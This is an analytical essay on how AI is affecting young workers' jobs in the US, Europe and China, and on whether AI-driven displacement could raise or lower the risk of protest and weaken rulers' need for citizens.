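The ILO estimates that 6.1 per cent of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 are in the categories most exposed to AI, according to Altiorem. The share is 14.3 per cent in high-income countries and 0.9 per cent in low-income ones, where far more people farm.

According to the South African outlet TechCentral, the ILO found in January 2026 that people under 24 with a university-level education face a higher risk of automation than less educated young people, partly because of the occupations they enter. OECD survey data in the same article suggest that young, highly educated people worry more than older workers about losing their jobs to AI.

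Exposed jobs are also becoming harder to enter without experience. More than half of the new skills employers ask for in these occupations are ones workers have traditionally learned on the job.

### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known evidence of harm to young workers comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American employees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together they had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI, using estimates of which tasks a language model could speed up.

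Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation for July 2025 gives a shortfall of 15 per cent, so the gap has widened since then.

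Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent over the period, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, total employment fell by only 2 per cent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss.

The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because of dismissals. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, and the decline was at least as large as in other occupations. Young hires' starting pay shows no clear link with exposure.

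Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined how people use AI in each occupation, with data from Anthropic on whether users of its model Claude hand over a task or work on it with Claude's help. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The effect shrank steadily with age and was close to zero for people over 40. Using AI as a helper was not linked to job losses among the young. Young workers may be more affected because AI can reproduce textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, more easily than knowledge gained through practice.

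### Interest rates, over-hiring and degrees

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology firms were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Either change could have reduced entry-level hiring even without AI.

To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms they could follow since 2018. They then repeated the comparison, allowing for other differences between the occupations:

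| Difference allowed for | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference. The occupations that suffer most when rates rise, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the test's measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office work.

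Over-hiring by technology firms does not explain the gap either. The estimate hardly changed when the economists excluded computer occupations, and shrank only slightly when they excluded technology firms.

Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Allowing for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap, and the smaller estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. With all three allowances, the true gap could be zero. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates, so anything that hurts graduate employment, possibly including pandemic disruption to schooling, will look like an effect of AI. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, allowing for degrees removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. They also found a gap among occupations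 with few graduates, which suggests that education is not the whole explanation.

More graduates competing for the same posts could raise graduate unemployment, but that alone would not explain why firms employ fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI than they did in 2022.

A general slowdown in hiring is harder to rule out. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews an argument that some apparent losses of entry-level jobs come from such a slowdown, not from decisions to replace juniors. Suppose a firm employs 100 people aged 22 to 25, with 25 of each age, and hires 25 people aged 22 each year to replace those who turn 26. If it starts hiring only 20 a year, it will have 95 young workers after one year and 80 after four, without dismissing anyone and with little change among its older staff. Jobs exposed to AI often require a degree, so people enter them at 22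 or later, and a slowdown will reduce this age group faster there than in jobs that people start at 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this could matter, but they found similar gaps among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree.

Exposed jobs were also declining relative to the least exposed jobs before ChatGPT. Their relative position improved by about 13 points during the pandemic and has since worsened by about 30. The first 13 points of that decline, complete by the time ChatGPT was released in November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 points took exposed jobs well below their 2018 and 2019 position, so the decline was more than a return to normal.

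The size of the gap between the most and least exposed occupations may be specific to ADP's clients, who include few very small firms. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the government weights its survey may explain some of the difference, but the 19 per cent figure is probably too high for the country as a whole.

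Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause, and that their estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices when they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

### Firms that adopt AI and firms that do not

If AI is reducing junior hiring, firms that use it should be cutting junior hiring more than firms that do not. Two large studies tested this and found opposite results.

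Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work. The 10,433 firms that had done so by March 2025 made up under 4 per cent of the firms but had about 16 per cent of the jobs.

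Junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower than at other firms. Senior employment did not change in this way. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Hosseini and Lichtinger report that slower hiring accounts for most of the fall. Adopters also became less likely than other firms to list tasks exposed to AI in advertisements for junior posts.

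Firms that adopted AI are unusually large, so they might also have reacted differently to higher interest rates. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested this using unexpected changes in monetary policy, and found no sign that junior jobs at adopters responded differently. They also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits both equally. The decline in junior jobs was still about 9 per cent. Advertisements for junior posts also fell, so a shortage of applicants is an unlikely cause.

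*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and customer support staff. Using chatbots had no detectable effect on workers' earnings, and an average effect larger than 2 per cent is unlikely. Early-career employment had fallen in several of these occupations, as in the United States, but it had fallen just as much at workplaces that did not encourage staff to use chatbots as at those that did.

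Humlum and Vestergaard also calculated the largest effect their results allow. About 43 per cent of the workplaces encouraged chatbot use, which could have reduced the share of early-career staff there by at most a third of a percentage point. That amounts to at most 0.14 points across all workplaces. The share actually fell by about 0.6 points, so chatbot use can explain less than a quarter of the fall.

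The two studies measure different kinds of AI adoption. A Danish manager who lets staff use a chatbot makes a much smaller change than an American firm that hires a specialist to rebuild its work around AI. The Danish data also end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since then.

Employers' expectations of AI could also help explain the difference. The American decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, before firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that some firms stopped filling posts they expected AI to take over. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that if Danish employers did the same whether or not they encouraged chatbot use, comparing the two groups would not show the effect. Jobs lost to mistaken expectations may come back, but people who went without work in the meantime would still have lost experience.

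French evidence lies between the two. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Fewer permanent contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

### Unemployment in American public statistics

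Slow hiring does not necessarily make many more young people unemployed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines June to August 2026, months when unemployment among new graduates is usually highest. Fairlie and Wu chose that summer because it might be the first in which firms used AI widely enough for an effect to appear.

Graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu included people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher but still did not increase significantly in 2026. They found some evidence of a link between unemployment and remote work, which other researchers have also blamed for weak hiring of juniors. Yale's Budget Lab found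 no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland sorted people by occupation and found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs any faster.

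Both results can be true, because graduates who cannot find the office jobs they trained for may take shop work instead, and so not count as unemployed. Campante and Chor found that underpaid graduates like these are more likely to protest.

Earlier downturns produced much the same pattern without AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) used government records to compare employees aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, both in industries exposed to generative AI and in other industries. By the end of 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 per cent relative to the other groups. The same measure fell by 15 to 18 per cent in the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and the years after them.

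In the earlier episodes, exposed industries also lost older workers, but since 2022 older workers' employment in these industries seems to have held steady or risen. The recent fall is also unusually large for a period without a downturn. Neither difference proves that AI is responsible, and Meng and Chen could not rule out interest rates as the cause. In a separate household survey, the fall among young workers was about 12 per cent by one method and 2 per cent by another, and the smaller estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

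### What is known about China

The evidence from China is mostly individual cases and company news. *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing whose boss asked whether AI could soon do coding jobs. Two weeks later the company dismissed Fei and about 160 colleagues. A translator in Chengdu said that pay in the trade had fallen by more than half over several years. Large Chinese technology companies have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI.

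AI has spread quickly to many employers. According to the market research firm IDC, 47.5 per cent of Chinese industrial firms said they used AI models and agents in 2025, up from 9.6 per cent in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, companies released about 75 per cent fewer short dramas with live actors than a year earlier, as producers turned to generative AI.

None of this shows how many young people have missed out on a first job. AI cannot be the main cause of China's youth unemployment, which had already reached a record high in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release and during a property slump. AI may be making the problem worse now, but officials may not know whether it is, because the government ordered a special survey of how firms' use of AI affects jobs only in October 2026.

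The economist Eswar Prasad told Chan and Fu that AI could severely disrupt employment in China and harm social stability. Xuenan Cao, a professor at San Francisco Bay University, pointed out that the country's workforce is shrinking and that automation could make up for some of the loss.

### The Wuhan robotaxi dispute

In 2024 the technology company Baidu was rolling out driverless taxis in Wuhan under the name Luobo Kuaipao, or "Radish Run". Late that June a local taxi company published a letter about its shrinking margins and its drivers' falling incomes. Most of its complaints concerned ride-hailing apps, which had been taking passengers from taxis for years, but Sheehan recounts that the passages on robotaxis started an argument online. In the letter, the taxi company accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers and said technology was leaving people at the bottom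 without enough to eat.

About two weeks later, a Baidu robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian in the city. The pedestrian was not seriously hurt, and people disagreed about who was at fault. But the accident drew many more people into the discussion of lost livelihoods, which became one of the most popular topics on Chinese social media.

Sheehan also heard an unconfirmed story that taxi drivers had organised a "strike" against the robotaxis by repeatedly hailing them and cancelling at the last minute, until the service could no longer function. He searched online and found no record of it. The story may be a rumour or a misunderstanding, or censors may have removed every trace, though Sheehan thinks such thorough censorship would be unusual. Even if the story is true, the action was closer to a blockade than a strike, because the drivers did not stop their own work.

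The documented events are a letter, a minor accident and an argument on social media, but they had a large effect. Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan that the outcry had led officials to take both job losses and the public's fear of them seriously. The pause in approvals for new robotaxis and for service in new cities also suggests this.

Sheehan finds this reaction out of proportion to the documented events. That makes him more inclined to believe the story of the drivers' action, because collective action over economic harm tends to get the Communist Party's attention. The reaction is weak evidence for the story, since the Party also watches closely for anger online and was already worried about a poor job market.

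Official language became more specific over the following year. China's first AI Safety and Governance Framework, from 2024, said that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment". The second version, in September 2025, warned of a significant decline in demand for traditional labour. Sheehan also reports a rumour that the vice premier He Lifeng was personally worried and commissioned a study of AI's effect on jobs.

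### How Chinese experts reordered their worries

Sheehan's survey of about a dozen Chinese policy experts fits this account. They ranked jobs sixth among seven AI risks in early 2024, a few months before the Wuhan dispute, and second in early 2026, when jobs and misinformation were far ahead of the other five.

The survey cannot show that Wuhan caused the change, because two more years of weak hiring and rapid progress in AI also passed between the two rounds. Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific", and if different people took part each time, that may explain some of the change. Participants may also have named the worries they thought appropriate to express. But they advise on regulation and company policy, so a change in what they think appropriate to say is still informative.

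In China, ordinary people's anxiety has often led them to take up AI. Shujing He, an analyst in Beijing, told Chan and Fu that there appeared to be far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere, and that people who feared for their jobs were often eager to start businesses with it. Poe Zhao, another analyst, quoted by Sheehan, thought the rush in early 2026 to learn OpenClaw, an AI agent, was closer to "career panic" than to enthusiasm. Censorship makes it hard to tell how many people are angry but keeping quiet.

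### Strikes over AI

Workers with a union and an employer to bargain with can fight over AI without a street protest. In the United States, about 11,500 film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Their main concern was pay, but they also won limits on AI, including a rule that studios may not require a writer to use it. Video game performers, whose contract covered roughly 2,500 people, went on strike from July 2024 to June 2025, largely to stop companies from using AI to copy their voices and movements without consent or payment.

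## How AI displacement could raise or lower the risk of protest

The film writers and video game performers who went on strike over AI had jobs, unions and employers to bargain with. Under the participation condition, people without these will join a protest if anger and the company of others outweigh lost earnings and the risk of punishment. AI could raise or lower each of these four factors. Few people have yet protested over jobs lost to AI, so most of the evidence comes from studies of industrial robots and from opinion surveys.

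### Why the risk could rise

Earlier machines mostly displaced farm and factory workers, but AI also threatens the office jobs that graduates expected to get. Graduates tend to live in cities and know one another from university. Campante and Chor found that education makes people more likely to protest when they earn less than they could expect.

King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which 45 per cent of British graduate workers feared that AI would replace their job, against 34 per cent of non-graduates. A third of university students expected AI to eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 22 per cent of the public. Expecting unrest does not mean they would join in, and students were also more likely than the public to think AI good for humanity. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) reports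 that in Latin America, by contrast, people with less education are more likely to fear losing their jobs to AI, so anger among graduates may be mainly a problem for richer countries.

AI could also affect many occupations at once, which would make displacement harder to escape by changing jobs. Wu and Sun, in *Little to Lose*, surveyed more than 2,400 factory workers in Guangdong, China's main export province. Most welcomed automation, which made their work safer and less monotonous at a time when factories were short of labour. Migrants from other parts of China worried about it less than local workers did. They got few benefits beyond pay, often had land at home, and expected to find another job that was no worse. The survey covered only people who still had factory jobs, so it missed anyone whom robots had already displaced.

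AI may remove some of these alternatives. According to Stephen G., many rural Chinese who lost work in construction and factories now drive for ride-hailing or delivery apps. If driverless vehicles spread while AI takes over call centres, the jobs that displaced workers would turn to next could disappear too. The Swing riots suggest this matters, since threshing machines increased rioting less where labourers could move to factory towns.

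The closest evidence that machines have increased protest in modern China comes from research on robots. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced employment by 7 per cent and hourly earnings by 8 per cent. An earlier paper by Giuntella and Wang, on Chinese cities from 2000 to 2016, found that robots also increased the number of labour-related strikes and protests. The job losses were concentrated in the state sector, where workers have an obvious authority to blame. They were larger among low-skilled, prime-age and older workers than among the young.

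It is less clear whether people will know whom to blame for jobs lost to AI. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, note that populist parties used to divert anger over automation towards trade and immigration. The researchers think politicians may attack AI directly, because it threatens more people, including many with high incomes. The companies that make AI are also famous, and 65 per cent of the British public expect the gains to go mainly to wealthy investors and large firms. Governments that promote AI may get some of the blame. Lu, Zhuang and Fan (2024), in *Losing trust when pursuing development*, found that the spread of robots reduced Chinese people's trust in their local government.

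*Beyond Misuse*, an article on AI and political violence, argues that AI often does harm for which no one is clearly responsible. For example, a worker may lose a job to an automated system without any executive having singled them out. The article suggests that anger may then turn on whoever is visible. In April 2026 a man who had written about human extinction allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The same month, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and a note at the house read "No Data Centers". Neither attack seems to have been about lost jobs.

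Blame is hardest to assign when firms simply stop hiring. A graduate rejected by 50 companies cannot tell which used AI, or whether any would have offered a job without it. Even when automation is clearly the cause, people may accept it. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022), an experiment on automation in general, found that Americans did not see it as particularly unfair to workers and thought firms were justified in automating.

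### Why the risk could fall

A strike works by costing the employer money, so it is less effective when software can do the strikers' work. Suppose a call centre has sales of $20,000 a day and pays 100 people $100 each a day. If they all strike, the firm loses $20,000 in sales but saves $10,000 in wages, so it is $10,000 a day worse off. If software can handle 70 per cent of the calls, the firm loses only $6,000 in sales and still saves $10,000 in wages, so the strike leaves it $4,000 a day better off, not counting the cost of the software.

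A firm that can operate without its staff would probably have dismissed them already, unless the law or the cost of severance stopped it. Weaker strikes are only partly good for the government, because workers who can no longer hurt their employer by staying at home may block its entrance or march on city hall instead.

AI also makes it easier to watch and punish protesters. Large crowds offer less safety if the police can use facial recognition to identify people from video afterwards, and facial recognition seems to have reduced unrest in China. Quiet arrests days later produce fewer shocking images than the shootings that brought more people onto the streets in Bangladesh and Nepal.

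When jobs disappear slowly, people have no single day or workplace to rally around. Suppose 1,200 people in a city lose their jobs, and each stays angry enough to march for three months. If they all lose their jobs in the same week, all of them are ready to march together. If 100 lose their jobs each month for a year, no more than about 300 are ready at any one time, and most of them have never met. The three-month figure is invented, but European surveys also suggest that recent job losses mobilise people and lasting ones do not.

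Graduates are a partial exception, because a whole year group starts looking for work at about the same time. Those who can't find it are therefore disappointed at about the same time, although by then they have left campus.

### A factory worker, a graduate and a driver

These effects differ from person to person. The table below gives illustrative values, in dollars, for a dismissed factory worker, a graduate whom no firm has hired, and a self-employed driver before and after losing some passengers to robotaxis. As in the earlier example of the clerk, the police can arrest 50 people however large the crowd is, so the smallest crowd a person will join is 50 × C ÷ (G + S − W).

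| | Dismissed factory worker | Graduate never hired | Driver before robotaxis | Driver after robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (G) | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Company of others (S) | 25 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Earnings given up (W) | 20 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| Harm if arrested (C) | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Smallest crowd they would join | about 770 | 1,500 | 12,000 | about 1,700 |

The factory worker is the most ready to protest because the job loss is recent, severance may be unpaid, and former colleagues live nearby. A day of protest costs the worker a day's casual earnings. AI does little to change this unless it also removes the other jobs the worker could take. The worker would then lose less income by protesting and would probably be angrier.

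The graduate gives up almost nothing by protesting, but spends the day alone, and a police record could rule out a government job. Having company makes a large difference. If an online group or old classmates raised the value of that company from $5 to $25, the graduate would join a crowd of about 1,070. A public event such as Bangladesh's quota ruling can create such a group overnight, but an employer's decision not to hire does not.

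The driver loses a day's fares by protesting, so will normally stay at work. If robotaxis cut those fares from $50 to $30, the driver is angrier and has less to lose by protesting, and the smallest crowd the driver would join shrinks by about 86 per cent. Gig workers lack a common workplace but do organise. Asian Labour Review's *The Return of Strikes in China* reports that factory strikes have become fewer and smaller since 2016, despite a revival in 2023, and that strikes have shifted towards services, especially platform work. Drivers can also put pressure on a platform by logging off together, which is less risky than a march.

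Surveillance could outweigh all of these differences. If software let the police identify and punish one protester in ten, whatever the size of the crowd, the expected punishment would be $100 for the factory worker, $150 for the graduate and $120 for the driver, and none of them would join. A government would need software accurate enough to do this, and enough officers and courts to act on the results.

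### What warnings about AI do to political attitudes

Researchers have tested whether warnings that AI will destroy jobs make people more politically active. The largest of these experiments, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from an imaginary politician, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about policy and could choose one of three petitions to sign on Change.org.

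In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and made people much more likely to mention job losses, but it had no significant effect on their willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by 3 to 3.5 points. Support for redistribution rose slightly whichever statement people read, so the warning about jobs was probably not the reason.

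About 43 per cent of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 per cent did. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy views. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government, which both happened in between, may have made respondents forget the short text.

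Reading a statement made choices between the optimistic and pessimistic petitions less polarised in the whole sample, but more polarised among people not in employment, education or training (NEET). The researchers examined many subgroups, so the NEET result could be due to chance.

Other experiments suggest that fear of AI may make people withdraw from politics. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) describes two, with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI would replace workers reported less trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with AI's future development than those who read that it would create jobs. A survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries shows the same association. This resembles the withdrawal of young people who have been unemployed, but it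 begins before anyone has lost a job.

Warnings about a person's own job may have different effects from warnings about the economy. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and others showed workers videos of an AI model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Before ChatGPT existed, Golin and Rauh told workers how likely their occupation was to lose jobs to automation. The workers became more likely to say they would join a union, especially if the risk was higher than they had thought. This is one of the few results that point towards collective action.

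Information can also calm people. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that showing Americans and Germans scientific findings on the likely effects of automation reduced their worries about jobs. Some of the fear seems premature. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, although job advertisements and layoffs in exposed occupations had not responded significantly to its spread. Information would probably calm people less if job losses became visible.

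People who expect AI to take their job differ in their political reactions. *What is Work For?* (2026), a four-country survey, found that among about 1,500 British workers, the more strongly those who valued their job mainly for community or status believed AI would take it, the more they supported redistribution. This correlation does not show whether the belief caused the support. In a survey of Americans and Canadians by Borwein and colleagues, the 37.5 per cent who thought AI would replace workers' skills and harm consumers were more likely than optimists to want AI taxed and regulated, but also to want less immigration.

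None of these experiments measured protest. Most participants had not lost a job, and reading a paragraph is a much weaker experience than being dismissed. The results are therefore evidence that speeches about AI alone will not cause protest, but weaker evidence that unemployment caused by AI would not. Okubo and Wagner (2026), in *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, plan to question the participants in a Japanese experiment again in early 2027, which should provide more evidence on how long such effects last.

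These studies also come from democracies. The Chinese public seems much less hostile to AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites a survey in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, against fewer than 45 per cent of Americans. Some Chinese respondents may have hidden their doubts, but such widespread optimism would probably limit anger until people lost their own jobs.

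### The argument that rulers will stop needing people

Even if people protest, governments may have less reason to listen. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A state that relies on income taxes gains from good schools and honest courts, which make its citizens more productive. If AI did nearly all the work, that gain would disappear, and the state would rely on taxes from AI companies and other large firms.

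Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments that rely on oil or mineral revenue often neglect their people. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of OECD states, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. They suggest watching for when other countries' revenues start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

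*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, applies a similar argument to protest. If AI takes over administration, security and justice, the state will depend less on people's cooperation and become better at predicting and pre-empting resistance. Protests and public consultations might then have less effect, and governments would lose less by withdrawing civil liberties.

In the simple concession model, a revolt always succeeds. Adding a chance of failure shows how AI could affect concessions in opposite ways. If a revolt succeeds with probability s and leaves the poor with nothing when it fails, they gain by revolting if

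s × (1 − μ) > 1 − θ,

where θ is the share of income that goes to the rich and μ the share that a revolt destroys. In the earlier example, the poor received 55 out of 100 and would have 60 after a successful revolt. If better surveillance cut the chance of success from 100 to 90 per cent, a revolt would be worth only 54 on average, and the rich would no longer have to pay anything. But suppose AI also raised the share of the rich from 45 to 70, leaving the poor with 30. The rich would then have to keep paying until the chance of success fell to 50 per cent. More inequality makes concessions more necessary, and better policing makes them less so.

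Oil states show that rulers who do not need their people's work may still look after them. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

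*Position* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to care for citizens, but it misses this difference. It describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine take the Omani case more seriously, but doubt that it would survive advanced AI, because rulers could go back on their concessions, detect almost any conspiracy, and use autonomous drones against an uprising.

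### Why rulers may still need people

Until machines can replace soldiers and police officers, rulers depend on people to use force for them, and those people may be unwilling, as junior army officers in Bangladesh were. Drago and Laine themselves expect people to keep some physical work until robots improve. Graduates may therefore lose much of their bargaining power as workers while the government still relies on soldiers whose brothers and sisters are unemployed.

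In a democracy, an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, has since saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a state fund. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections could continue while AI-run government became too complex for voters to judge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that such scenarios are unrealistic because they ignore how society shapes the spread of technology. Voters, courts and officials can slow AI down long before it makes them irrelevant, as the Hangzhou and Beijing rulings on dismissals show on a small scale.

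Authoritarian rulers also care about their standing with the public. Scanlon describes a tacit bargain in China, in which people accept one-party rule in return for rising living standards, and cites field experiments in which Chinese local governments answered 36 per cent of citizens' queries, compared with 22 per cent in the United States. The pause in robotaxi approvals after the Wuhan dispute is stronger evidence of this concern, because the authorities made a concession to drivers whose work was starting to be automated. They seem to have acted from fear of unrest, not because the economy needed the drivers.

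Companies also need customers, so many Chinese economists fear the vicious circle of job losses and falling demand that Farquharson describes. Drago and Laine reply that the economy could increasingly run without ordinary consumers, as firms, states and the very rich buy land, energy, computing power and robots from one another.

That reply may hold for a fully automated economy, but most firms today sell to people who live on wages. Even so, each firm has little reason to keep staff just to support demand, because it pays their whole wage and gets back only the small part they spend on its products. Governments have a stronger reason to act, since they collect tax on spending throughout the economy. China's government depends heavily on value-added tax, so it would lose revenue if millions of displaced workers cut their spending, even if none of them protested.
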